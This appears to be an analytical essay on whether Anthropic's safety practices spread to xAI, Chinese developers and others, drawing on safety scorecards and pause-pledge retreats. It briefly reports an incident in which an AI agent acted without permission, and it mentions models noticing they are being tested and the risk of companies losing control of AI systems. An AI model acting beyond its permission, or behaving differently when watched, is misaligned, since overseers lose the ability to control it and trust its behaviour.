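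Moonshot is not on METR's list, although it is close to the frontier. Its Kimi K3 completed 48.1% of a set of very long programming tasks, compared with 45.0% for Anthropic's Fable 5 and 42.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to results SpaceXAI published with Grok 4.6.

Z.ai has kept up with capabilities far better than with safety practices, by Dubach's comparison of speeds. In August 2026, two months after Anthropic released Mythos 5 to selected partners, Z.ai said that GLM-5.3 had beaten that model on a cybersecurity benchmark (Semafor, *New Chinese model adds to AI competition*, 2026). Z.ai's promised safety framework was by then more than a year overdue.

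Chinese companies make their safety promises to each other and to the state. In December 2024, seven months after the Seoul summit, 17 of them, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu, signed safety commitments organised by China's government-backed AI Industry Alliance. They promised to set up safety teams, attack their own models before release to find weaknesses, protect data, and be more open about their practices. These promises overlap considerably with the Seoul commitments, but they do not appear to require a company to publish danger thresholds or say when it would hold a model back.

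Since August 2023, companies have also had to pass a state security assessment and register their models before offering generative AI to the Chinese public. The assessment deals largely with political and other forbidden content. The requirement is a real barrier to release and probably encourages developers to regard safety as something the government decides. One of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers described deferring entirely to official guidance as "complete passivity".

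Chinese officials are paying more attention to larger dangers from AI. In September 2025 China's most influential AI standards body released the second version of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which covers catastrophic risks and the misuse of open models more fully than the first. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, also found growing concern about loss of control. The framework is guidance rather than law, so its effect will depend on whether China builds good tests for it.

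In July 2025 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, published safety evaluations of 15 models, nine from Alibaba, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek. It rated one model "controllable", three low risk and nine medium risk, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. The other two were presumably high risk. But the institute did not name the models behind most of its results, so customers could not use them to choose a safer model and no company was held accountable for a bad score.

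Individual Chinese companies have published a little about safety. DeepSeek included a safety evaluation in its paper on the R1 model, which *Nature* published in September 2025, eight months after R1's release. DeepSeek rated the model, without additional filters, as moderately safe and comparable to OpenAI's GPT-4o. The Institute's reviewers thought Alibaba was more open than other Chinese developers about its models' tendency to misbehave, and that it had dealt properly with an incident in which an AI agent acted without permission. Z.ai was the only Chinese company to answer the Institute's 2026 survey.

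### Shanghai AI Laboratory

The closest Chinese equivalent to a Western safety framework is the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, published in July 2025 by the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research laboratory, and Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation. It sets "red lines", which mark intolerable risk, and "yellow lines", which give early warning that a model is approaching them. The risks it covers include biological and chemical weapons, hacking, deception by the model, self-replication and uncontrolled AI research.

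The laboratory also tested recent models against its own yellow and red lines and found that none had crossed a red line. For biological and chemical risks, it could not rule out that most of the models had already crossed the yellow line. A developer using this result would have to investigate further before its next release. Anthropic's and DeepMind's early-warning tests are supposed to work the same way.

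The resemblance extends to the wording, since "intolerable" is the Seoul commitments' word for thresholds, and to the list of risks, which is close to the ones Western developers track. Chinese safety researchers evidently read the same documents as researchers elsewhere, whom they sometimes meet. Around the time of the French summit, leading Chinese institutions set up the China AI Safety and Development Association as a counterpart to the American and British AI safety institutes. In *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) expected its work to depend on how it handled obstacles at home and tension abroad.

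In China, safety ideas have reached researchers and standards officials much more than the companies that release the strongest models. There seems to be no public evidence that Z.ai, Alibaba, DeepSeek or Moonshot has adopted the Shanghai framework.

### Imitation, regulation or embarrassment

The table sets each main change beside the events around it.

| Change | Date | Events around it | Likeliest source |
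|---|---|---|---|
| Pledge by 17 Chinese companies | December 2024 | Seoul commitments that May | Imitation of a summit text, through an industry body |
| Meta's framework and xAI's draft | February 2025 | Deadline at the French summit | A shared pledge |
| xAI's final framework and Grok 4 card | August 2025 | Criticism in July; EU rules in force from 2 August | Embarrassment and regulation |
| xAI's framework for California | 30 December 2025 | SB 53 in force from 1 January | Regulation |
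| xAI's framework in European terms | 30 June 2026 | EU enforcement from 2 August | Regulation |
| Grok 4.5 card | 14 July 2026 | Launch without one six days earlier | Regulation or embarrassment |
| Invitation-only access to Grok 4.7's hacking abilities | September 2026 | Similar schemes at OpenAI and Anthropic | Imitation |

Regulation has the clearest record of influencing xAI, because the company twice rewrote its safety framework shortly before a legal deadline and cited the relevant rules in the text. Public criticism seems to work quickly but briefly. xAI published a model card for Grok 4 within weeks of being criticized, but a year later it launched another model without one.

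Direct imitation of a rival explains rather little here, and mostly involves measures that are cheap or help sales. xAI's December framework includes a test borrowed from Anthropic that measures how readily a model flatters its users. Restricting access to hacking tools also suits a company that wants to sell to security firms. Any indirect influence Anthropic had through the Seoul commitments or SB 53 depended on summits and legislatures to reach these developers.

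### Why influence may stop here

Amodei's theory depends on pressure from customers, recruits and the press. That pressure is weaker on these companies, for somewhat different reasons.

xAI first sold Grok largely to people who wanted fewer refusals, and a reputation for caution would have put some of them off. This may be changing. Axios described Grok 4.5 as a tool for coding and office work more than a consumer chatbot, and xAI's longest safety card came out a month after that launch. Large companies ask suppliers for safety documents. If that is why the cards grew, customers are pushing xAI in the direction Amodei predicted, though the European deadline fell at the same time and would explain the change just as well.

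Open weights are a more basic problem because Anthropic's main safeguards against weapons are filters that run on its own computers, and a developer cannot attach those to a file that people download. It also cannot ban a dangerous user or reserve the full model for vetted partners. To follow the norm, an open developer would have to remove dangerous knowledge during training, which is difficult, or give up its business model by keeping its strongest models closed. Adopting the same framework is therefore harder for Z.ai or Mistral than for OpenAI. CAISI finished assessing GLM-5.2 three weeks after Z.ai released the weights, too late for any finding to change who had them.

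Staff ties between American and Chinese developers are also thin. Engineers move between Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI, and they criticise one another's employers in public. A researcher choosing between Alibaba and DeepSeek is less likely to have an Anthropic offer to compare. Anthropic's sales ban and its support for export controls also give Chinese executives little reason to be seen following its lead.

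A failing grade from an American nonprofit also does little harm to Chinese developers such as DeepSeek, whose standing at home depends more on their regulators and on how well their models perform.

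## What safety scorecards show about convergence

The choice of examples can bias evidence gathered one company at a time. Scorecards are a useful check because they assess many developers on the same questions. In a race to the top, followers' scores would move closer to the leader's while the leader's score held steady or rose.

Three studies have scored enough developers to measure how far apart they are on safety. Only the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index can show whether that gap has changed, because it has several editions that are roughly comparable. The other two each measured the gap at one point in time.

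### Four editions of the AI Safety Index

The series began in December 2024 with the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024). For each edition, the institute's staff collect company documents, news reports and benchmark results, and send the companies a questionnaire. A panel of outside experts, mostly professors, then grades each company from A+ to F in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities), governance, and information sharing. An A is worth 4 points and an F is worth 0. The institute averages the reviewers' grades in each domain, then averages the six domain scores.

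| | Dec 2024 | July 2025 | Dec 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.13 | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 1.32 | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.55 | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | 0.65 | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | 1.11 | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| xAI | 0.75 | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | – | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 |
| Alibaba | – | – | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| Mistral | – | – | – | 0.33 |
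| *Indicators* | 42 | 33 | 35 | 37 |
| *Reviewers* | 7 | 6 | 8 | 7 |

Anthropic has come first in all four editions but has never scored above a C+. Five other companies also appear in every edition, and the next table shows how many points each was behind Anthropic.

| Points behind Anthropic | Dec 2024 | July 2025 | Dec 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.81 | 0.54 | 0.36 | 0.38 |
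| Google DeepMind | 0.58 | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| Meta | 1.48 | 1.58 | 1.57 | 1.34 |
| Z.ai | 1.02 | 2.02 | 1.55 | 1.78 |
| xAI | 1.38 | 1.41 | 1.50 | 2.01 |
| Average of the five | 1.05 | 1.29 | 1.11 | 1.23 |

The average gap grew slightly over the whole period. OpenAI more than halved its gap and Meta narrowed its own slightly, but Google DeepMind's grew marginally, and xAI's and Z.ai's grew a lot.

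The choice of starting point matters, though, because the institute cut the number of indicators and largely rewrote the domain on openness between the first two editions. Anthropic's grade in that domain went from D+ to A-, which accounts for most of its overall rise. From July 2025, after the rewrite, four of the five followers gained between 0.16 and 0.24 points on Anthropic, whose score stayed flat. Only xAI fell back. This is the strongest evidence for Amodei's view in the index.

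The gains stopped in the July 2026 edition. It kept all 35 indicators from December 2025 and added two, on safety incidents and military use, so these two editions are the easiest to compare. Of the eight companies in both, only Meta scored higher. The three leaders lost just 0.01 to 0.07 points, while xAI and DeepSeek each lost more than half a point.

Part of the fall in grades since the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) was in risk assessment. Six of the eight companies got a lower grade in that domain seven months later, including Anthropic and OpenAI, which both went from B to C+. Reviewers may simply expect more testing now that models are more dangerous, but at least one practice did disappear. In July 2025 the institute praised Anthropic for running the only trials with human participants on biological risk. A year later its reviewers found that no company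 had run such trials on the flagship models they assessed. Anthropic may have had good reasons, since these trials are slow, but in this case the leader fell to the level of the other companies.

Publishing whistleblowing policies is another practice that did spread, and OpenAI led. In July 2025 it was the only one of seven companies that had published its full policy. It did so only after the press revealed clauses that barred staff from criticising the company. The institute advised the others to match OpenAI. Anthropic promised to publish a policy and had done so by July 2026. Google DeepMind and Meta have shared some details.

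The institute may deserve some credit for that. It intends the index to put reputational pressure on companies, and its president, Max Tegmark, talks of using the index to drive a "race to the top". If the pressure works, the index could lead companies to improve together without any of them following Anthropic.

### How far to trust small changes

Z.ai scored 1.11, then 0.62, 1.12 and 0.88, and published no safety framework during that time. DeepSeek went from 0.37 to 1.02 and back down to 0.47. Both companies' scores swung by about half a point while their published policies barely changed, which suggests that a change of 0.2 proves little. The top companies' scores are probably steadier, because reviewers have far more to read about Anthropic than about DeepSeek.

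The panel changes too, and only four people have sat on all four panels. Reviewers decide how to weight each indicator, not every reviewer grades every domain, and the institute keeps individual grades confidential. Outsiders therefore can't recalculate the scores for those four people alone, which would be the obvious way to separate changes in the companies from changes in the judges.

Letter grades exaggerate small changes in score. OpenAI's grade fell from C+ to C when its score dropped by 0.03 points. The July 2026 report gives the grade as C in its scorecard but C+ in its text. The conversion from letters to points has stayed the same.

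Participation in the questionnaire has also been uneven. In 2024 only xAI and Zhipu gave substantive answers. Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta pointed to documents they had already published, and OpenAI declined to take part. The institute lowered one domain grade by one step for companies that did not engage, which reduced their overall score by roughly 0.05 points, too little to explain OpenAI's later rise. By 2026 Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai were all answering, while xAI failed to submit for the first time. The institute can't check official company reports, so it has to assume they are true.

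The institute also advocates for regulation. Tegmark responded to the July 2025 results by saying that self-regulation "simply isn't working" and calling for legally binding standards. One indicator records whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe, which is more a political position than a safety practice. Sneha Revanur, one of the four permanent reviewers, founded Encode, the advocacy group where Calvin works. Anthropic has still come first, and the institute's advocacy probably helps it against OpenAI and Google, because the index gives credit for supporting safety laws. Part of Anthropic's lead may therefore reflect how much it agrees with the institute about regulation.

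The latest edition only covers evidence up to 3 June 2026. It leaves out the summer's break-ins, the embedded evaluators and Anthropic's training delay, so the top of the scorecard could look rather different in the next edition.

Other scorecards have similar problems. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which grades how much developers disclose, changed its indicators and deliberately made its standards stricter, so its scores are not directly comparable with those from earlier editions. xAI tied for last, with 14 points.

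### Frameworks scored against aviation and nuclear power

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a December 2025 paper from SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies risk management, assesses only what companies commit to in their published safety frameworks. It scores all twelve frameworks on 65 criteria taken from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, from 0% for no mention to 100% for the highest possible standard. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: finding risks, analysing them, treating them, and governing the process. One researcher scored first and others checked. SaferAI published the quotation and reasoning behind each of the 780 scores, so readers can dispute the study in detail much more easily than the Safety Index.

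| Company | Score | Company | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | Amazon | 18% |
| OpenAI | 33% | xAI | 16% |
| G42 | 24% | Nvidia | 16% |
| Meta | 21% | Magic | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | Naver | 10% |
| Microsoft | 18% | Cohere | 8% |

The median score is 18%. Scores are this low partly because the benchmark includes practices from aviation, which has had decades to develop them, while AI companies have had about two years.

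A company that copied every best practice of its peers would score 54%, which is 20 points higher than Anthropic, the leader. If companies had been copying the leader closely, this gap would be small. The size of the gap means that much of the industry's best practice is at other companies and that Anthropic had not adopted it.

Governance shows most clearly how unevenly good practices have spread. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Officer, an executive who approves training and release decisions under the RSP. SaferAI gave Anthropic 75% for this post, while eight of the other eleven companies scored zero. OpenAI scored 90% for its Safety Advisory Group, which reviews test results and advises the leadership, but Anthropic scored only 10% on that criterion. G42 scored 90% for a risk committee, and Nvidia got credit for rehearsing emergencies. These measures are far easier to adopt than a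 pause in development, so the practice of naming an executive or forming a committee should have spread easily if example alone were enough.

One element does look copied. Anthropic had a perfect score for saying how often it tests its models, because it specified both a time interval and an increase in computing power. Only Naver came close, promising tests every three months or whenever performance grows sixfold. Anthropic's first policy also used a three-month interval, though that is not an unusual period for a company to choose.

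On some criteria, no company set an example for others to follow. For instance, all twelve, including Anthropic, scored zero for promising not to interfere with what outside evaluators publish.

The study scores written commitments, so companies get no credit for unwritten safety work and lose no points for breaking their promises. xAI scored 16%, the same as Nvidia, although it had released Grok 4 without publishing the test results its draft framework had promised. SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which came third, so that result deserves some caution. SaferAI also scored the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, which still contained the implied pause, so Anthropic's one-point lead over OpenAI predates its retreat.

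### Promises to the White House

In July 2023 seven companies signed eight voluntary commitments to the White House, such as testing models before release, protecting model weights and reporting limitations to the public. Eight more signed that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and answered them for all 16 companies, using only what each company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers answered every question separately, agreed on about three-quarters of the answers and settled the rest by discussion.

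OpenAI came first with 83.3%, followed by Anthropic (80.0%), Google (76.7%), Microsoft (73.3%), and Amazon and Meta (66.7% each). Those six were the only members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in July 2023 to develop shared safety practices. They averaged 74.4%, while the other ten companies averaged 40.7%. The highest score among those ten was IBM's 53.3%.

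The study can't show that Forum membership raises companies' scores, though it could well do so, since the Forum publishes technical reports partly to help members meet such commitments. The six members were also among the first seven companies to sign, so early signing explains the scores nearly as well. The seventh, Inflection, never joined the Forum and scored 36.7%, which hints at an effect of membership, but it is only one company. The ten companies outside the Forum also include Adobe, Salesforce and Palantir, whose main business is not training frontier models. Wang and colleagues themselves object that the White House asked companies with very different businesses to promise the same things.

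Some of the scores are also less informative than they look. Companies averaged 92% on labelling AI-generated images and audio, mostly because many of them don't make any and passed by default. The lowest average was for the security of model weights, at 17% in one part of the paper and 23% in another. The difference seems to come from how the researchers counted Palantir. The low score fits the hypothesis that practices outsiders can see spread fastest, but it can't confirm it, because hidden practices will always score low in a study that counts only published evidence.

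The six Forum members also score higher in SaferAI's results, averaging 24% against 14% for the other six companies. The gap is smaller and the groups overlap, since G42 scores higher than four of the six members. Within the Forum, Anthropic and OpenAI score at least 12 points above the rest. So the two companies that compete most directly with each other have the most similar records on paper, which fits Amodei's account, but OpenAI scores higher than Anthropic in the White House study.

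### The retreat on pausing

The July 2026 panel was most worried about promises to pause. It found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided their pledges to pause unilaterally, in some cases by making them depend on competitors. The companies' reasons varied, and Anthropic partly cited flaws in its pledge's original design. One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The Future of Life Institute reported the panel's view that weakening these pledges encourages a race to the bottom.

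Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who has sat on every panel, went further, saying that companies now plan to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". That is too strong a claim about all of them, because Anthropic had held back its Mythos models that spring while it built safeguards. Axios more soberly described a voluntary system that is eroding before governments have built a durable replacement.

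The other three developers had made their promises conditional well before Anthropic dropped its own, so the reviewer who blamed Anthropic has the order of events partly wrong. But Anthropic did not merely follow them, because it had added the first broad exception.

The panel's grades for safety frameworks barely register any of this:

| Safety frameworks grade | Dec 2024 | July 2025 | Dec 2025 | July 2026 |
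|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | D+ | C | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | D- | C | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | D- | D+ | C+ | C |
| Meta | F | D+ | D+ | C- |
| xAI | F | D+ | D+ | D |
| Z.ai | F | F | D- | D- |

Anthropic's grade rose in the same edition in which the panel told it to reverse the change. Meta's grade also rose, although the panel listed it among the companies that had backed away. Reviewers evidently gave more weight to what the two companies had added, such as outside reviews of Anthropic's Risk Reports and Meta's fuller account of possible threats. The first edition had a separate indicator for conditional pauses. Later editions replaced its eight framework indicators with four broad headings borrowed from SaferAI, so the scorecard no longer has a separate indicator for whether a company has promised to pause.

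On grades alone, this domain is the index's strongest evidence of a race to the top, because the leader's grade rose and so did most of the others. Much of that rise came from companies publishing something for the first time. Meta and xAI, for instance, had no framework in December 2024.

All three studies best fit a division into two groups. In the upper group, Anthropic and OpenAI are close together, and Google DeepMind is near them on the Safety Index but well behind on its written commitments. In the lower group, xAI, Mistral and the Chinese developers are far below and, on the latest figures, mostly not getting closer. Meta is the only company that has moved steadily from the lower group towards the upper one, and it is still about 0.7 points behind Google DeepMind. The upper group has converged somewhat, with nearly all of the change coming from OpenAI. It has also converged on pausing,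 which would have been the biggest sacrifice for these companies, but on a weaker promise than the one Anthropic started with.

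## Whether setting norms requires building frontier models

The Future of Life Institute builds no frontier models, yet several developers now answer its questionnaire, and some have published policies the institute asked for. Anthropic may have influenced its rivals, but that might not justify its strategy if the company could have had much the same influence without building some of the world's most capable AI.

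In his October 2026 reply to Calvin, which Mowshowitz reprinted, Amodei wrote that the forces behind the race to the top are "hugely more effective" if the company is at the frontier, and that he had learned this repeatedly. Constantin paraphrased him as saying that the strategy only works at the frontier. That claim is stronger and much easier to refute, since a single norm spread by a nonprofit would disprove it. Amodei's own wording allows for such cases, as long as a frontier company is far more effective.

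Dubach, summarising Anthropic's reasoning, writes that frontier status helps the company hire the best alignment researchers and gives it credibility on policy, and that rivals copy its practices once they see them work. Together with the research argument Anthropic has made since 2023, that gives four supposed advantages: access to the strongest models, proof that a business can afford a safeguard, pressure on rivals competing for staff and customers, and a hearing from governments.

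### Who started each norm

| Practice | Who devised it | First frontier developer to take it up | Who made it common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety frameworks | ARC Evals (now METR) | Anthropic, September 2023 | The British government and the Seoul summit |
| Model and system cards | Researchers mostly at Google, 2018 | OpenAI, 2022–23 | Developers, their critics, then lawmakers |
| Outside tests for dangerous abilities | ARC Evals | OpenAI and Anthropic, by March 2023 | METR, Apollo Research, and the British and American AI institutes |
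| Interpretability | Teams at Google and OpenAI, and universities | Anthropic, as a major programme on language models | Anthropic, Google DeepMind, universities and start-ups |
| Filters against weapons misuse | Anthropic, building on ordinary content filters | Anthropic, May 2025 | OpenAI followed; still limited to a few developers |
| Safety scorecards | Stanford and the Future of Life Institute | xAI and Zhipu, which gave the Institute substantive answers in 2024 | The Future of Life Institute |
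| Disclosure laws | European and Californian legislators, with campaign groups | Anthropic, which endorsed SB 53 | Legislatures in the EU, California, New York and Illinois |

Outsiders devised four of the seven norms: frameworks, capability tests, scorecards and disclosure laws. Google's researchers devised model cards, but the idea doesn't require a strong model. Encode, Calvin's group, co-sponsored SB 53. Anthropic was mostly an early adopter of other people's ideas, which is still a real contribution.

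But only a developer can adopt a safety framework or hand over a model for testing, so the third column in those rows had to name a developer. Norm-setters evidently need a frontier company's cooperation, but that doesn't mean they need to own one. ARC Evals persuaded both OpenAI and Anthropic to let it test their models before either had published a framework. Without Anthropic, it could have worked through OpenAI, though perhaps later and with a weaker example.

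### Access to the strongest models

Anthropic argued in its March 2023 essay *Core Views on AI Safety* that large models behave differently from small ones, so researchers who want to make powerful AI safe have to work on large models. This is hard to dispute, since nobody could study how models notice that they are being tested until some models did.

But this is an argument for access, which doesn't require being in first place. In a forum discussion of the essay, also titled *Anthropic's core views on AI safety*, one commenter recalled an Anthropic employee saying that the company wanted to stay near the front to keep its research relevant, but not to lead, to avoid speeding up the race. The remark is second-hand, but the reasoning holds up because a model a few months behind the best one shows most of the same behaviour.

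Researchers outside frontier developers have done a lot with access to those developers' models. Mikita Balesni, a founding member of Apollo Research, was one of the first people to notice models becoming aware of evaluations, according to *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an open letter that Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote after OpenAI fired them from its safety staff in 2026. Before any of them joined OpenAI to work on safety, the three had started a position paper with researchers from across the industry on monitoring models' written reasoning. Jasmine Wang, who had led a team at the UK AI Security Institute, later coined the term "pacing", which Amodei and others now use for slowing frontier AI development.

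Outsiders' access to a company's models is limited because the company decides what they may see and for how long. Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team for METR in the summer of 2026, warns in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026) that a company could lose control of its systems without the public ever knowing. Open models don't help with this danger, because it comes from the models companies keep private.

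Embedded evaluators narrow the gap without building models themselves, and Anthropic was the first company to admit them under the current arrangements. This is a reason to have a careful company at the frontier, at least until governments can require such access.

### Proof that a business can afford a safeguard

The role in Amodei's argument that outsiders could least easily fill is showing that safeguards are commercially practical. A university group could have designed a filter for weapons questions, but it could not have shown that a company with millions of users can run one without serious harm to its business.

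Besides writing the filters, Anthropic had to build them into its live service, keep them cheap, answer customers whose harmless requests they blocked, decide who deserved an exemption, and get the partners that resell Claude to run them too. It reduced the filters' computing costs along the way, which matters to rivals deciding whether they can afford them. A company far behind the frontier would have learned less, because its models would not have been dangerous enough to need the filters.

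OpenAI could have produced the same proof and nearly did, since its own framework required similar safeguards two months later. Demonstrations by frontier developers can also discourage imitation. Anthropic eventually told the industry that a single company could not bear the most demanding safeguard, a pause in development.

Outsiders can also show that some safety practices are feasible. Benton went to METR partly to change companies' incentives by showing that independent checks are possible. METR's eleven weeks inside Anthropic are now a counterexample to any developer's claim that such checks would be impractical, although METR needed a company willing to host it.

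### Staff and customers

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic, quit the industry and accused both companies of "playing with our lives", according to BNN Bloomberg's *'They're playing with our lives'* (2026). Coxon's move to Anthropic is an example of the recruiting pressure Amodei describes, but the resignation suggests that a careful company becomes less attractive to the people who care most about safety if it appears to be racing as hard as the others.

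Nonprofits also compete for these researchers, with far less money. Yoshua Bengio, a Montreal computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award, founded LawZero in 2025 to build AI that is safe by design. Canada and Germany have given it CAN$300 million, according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026). That is about the size of the Pentagon contract Anthropic could afford to lose. LawZero can attract researchers with strong convictions, but it can put little pressure on OpenAI's recruiting.

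Building frontier models matters even more for influence through customers. METR has no product that a bank could buy instead of ChatGPT, so only a company with a comparable model can take OpenAI's business. Anthropic can therefore put commercial pressure on OpenAI, but that pressure doesn't necessarily favour safety, because some customers prefer a supplier with good safety documents and others are put off by strict filters.

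### A hearing from governments

The forum essay *Anthropic, and taking "technical philosophy" more seriously* describes Anthropic's strategy as staying on the frontier so that it reliably has "a seat at the table". There is evidence that it has one. Congressional offices do not ask many organisations what their proposals would look like as a bill, but Anthropic's Anthony Cimino said, in a statement Mowshowitz quotes, that federal policymakers had wanted to know this about the company's proposals.

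But influence isn't limited to frontier developers either, as Encode's role in SB 53 shows. Outsiders also reach senior policymakers. Bengio briefed the United Nations Security Council on the summer's AI incidents around the start of October. Altman and Amodei also spoke, and Bengio (2026) says in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* that their speeches were very similar to his. Days later, Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton joined 400 scientists in calling for an international AI regulator (Nichols, 2026, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulation*). Their letter also called for AI breaches to be made public.

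Building frontier models has also brought Anthropic unwelcome attention. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* describes the company's relationship with the American national security establishment as "seemingly tortured". It also covers a report from 4 June 2026 in which Anthropic urged rivals and partners to build a multilateral system of AI arms control. Eight days later the American government imposed the export controls that took two of Anthropic's models offline, a risk that a nonprofit without models does not face.

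Anthropic probably gets more chances than METR or Encode to shape the details of a law. But it also has more to lose from a strict law, and the bill it drafted was weaker than many outsiders wanted. If lawmakers listen to Anthropic more but it asks for weaker rules, its advantage over outside groups is smaller than its access suggests.

### The critics and the replies

In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (29 November 2026), CA23 concedes more to Anthropic than most critics do. The essay grants that commercial success is "extremely useful for policy influence", that Anthropic probably improved some rivals' practices, and that its strategy is one of very few fully worked-out plans for making AI safe in the long run. CA23 still rejects the strategy, because Anthropic seems likely to race to the most capable AI it thinks it can control, pause to spend its lead on alignment research, then let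 AI improve itself further and gamble on a "pivotal act", a single decisive intervention that removes the danger from other people's AI.

If that is the plan, better system cards along the way matter little compared with the final gamble. Anthropic's defenders can answer that CA23 infers the plan from the company's behaviour, and that Amodei denies trying to win a race to safe AI. A day after the essay appeared, Anthropic announced its training delay, which a company racing as fast as possible would not do. But the delay is also compatible with the middle stage of the plan CA23 describes, so it doesn't settle whether Anthropic is following that plan.

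Nate Soares, a prominent advocate of halting the development of superintelligence, makes the narrower charge that AI companies excuse themselves by arguing that they can't stop the race but can take part in it more safely than their competitors. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, posted as So8res (2026), he says he isn't confident whether this is moral. He is confident that anyone who takes on the job has an even greater responsibility to do everything possible to "*change the circumstances*".

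His example is a television interview in September, in which Anderson Cooper asked Amodei whether AI could kill all humans. By Soares's account, Amodei turned to Coxon's resignation, and the closest he came to an answer was saying that the chance of things going wrong was "not all that high". A company preparing for a stock market listing has reasons to sound reassuring that a nonprofit does not have. The day before Soares's post, the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) announced a joint statement with a similar complaint, that Anthropic warns about self-improving AI while racing to build it first.

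Anthropic can reply that it has tried to change the circumstances through the June call for arms control, Amodei's essays on pacing and its support for several state laws. That still looks inadequate by Soares's standard of doing everything in its power. The computing deals on Calvin's list are worth 25,000 times the $20 million Anthropic gave to a political group that favours AI safeguards. The comparison is unfair in that computing earns revenue and political influence doesn't grow in proportion to spending. But if Anthropic is at the frontier to gain influence, critics can reasonably ask how much of its effort goes into influence.

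Bengio's open letter goes furthest, asking people who prioritise safety to leave frontier companies. He concedes that insiders have "vastly more information and resources" than the public, and says he isn't judging those who stay. But he objects that safety teams are not slowing the race enough, because their work sometimes conflicts with the company's main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He also rejects each company's belief that it must win the race because only it will use the technology morally.

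The usual reply is that less conscientious people would replace those who leave. Benton says many former colleagues feel caught between that outcome and taking part in enormous harm. Some jobs also exist only inside a developer. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) explained that he was leaving a large funder of AI safety work to help design Claude's character, which nobody can do from a university. The 394 OpenAI employees who signed the pacing petition also had leverage over the company that professors would not have had.

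That leverage lasts only as long as the employer tolerates it. Korbak and colleagues wrote that their firing had left their former colleagues at OpenAI afraid to speak. They deny leaking to the press and say other versions of events are circulating. Resignations also have some influence, partly because former employees are credible about the company. Coxon's resignation came up in a national television interview within weeks.

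The replies to Bengio are good reasons for some careful people to work at existing companies. Amodei's argument has to justify the much larger step of running another such company and keeping it at the frontier.

### Weighing better norms against a faster race

Keeping a third strong competitor at the frontier may bring dangerous systems forward, even if, as the events of 2022 suggest, the race would have started without Anthropic. Any benefit to norms has to cover that cost. Suppose Anthropic's presence speeds up the field by m months. Let g be the share of the total risk that one more month of preparation would remove, and n the share that Anthropic removes by improving norms. Its presence then lowers risk only if

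$$n > g \times m$$

If Anthropic brings dangerous systems forward by three months, and each month of preparation would have removed 1% of the risk, better norms have to remove more than 3% to reduce risk overall. If each month would have removed 5%, they have to remove more than 15%.

Nobody has measured any of these quantities. The figure for n should also exclude what METR, governments and campaign groups would have achieved anyway, which includes most of the scorecards and a good part of the frameworks. That leaves mainly the weapons filters, some months of earlier adoption and help in opening companies to evaluators as Anthropic's contribution.

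The benefits of safety norms and the harms of faster AI progress may concern different dangers. Filters reduce the risk that a person misuses a model, while lost time mostly hurts research on keeping control of AI systems, so weighing them against each other depends on how likely each catastrophe is. Lost time is also permanent, whereas companies can withdraw a norm, as they did with the pause. But faster progress may bring medical and economic benefits that the inequality leaves out, and critics who argue only that Anthropic sped up AI progress have not shown that its total effect is negative.

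Amodei argues for slowing down now but sees little point in having done so in 2023. If he is right, g was small in 2023 and is large today. Joining the frontier then was a way to gain influence while doing fairly little harm, and each month of added speed now does far more harm than it did then.

The balance depends most on how hard the technical problem is. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic looks great if its approaches can solve the problems, and that things look grim for everyone if they can't. CA23 allows that the strategy might be optimal if the risk of misaligned AI is negligible. Amodei evidently doesn't think the risk is negligible, since he is asking the industry to slow down.
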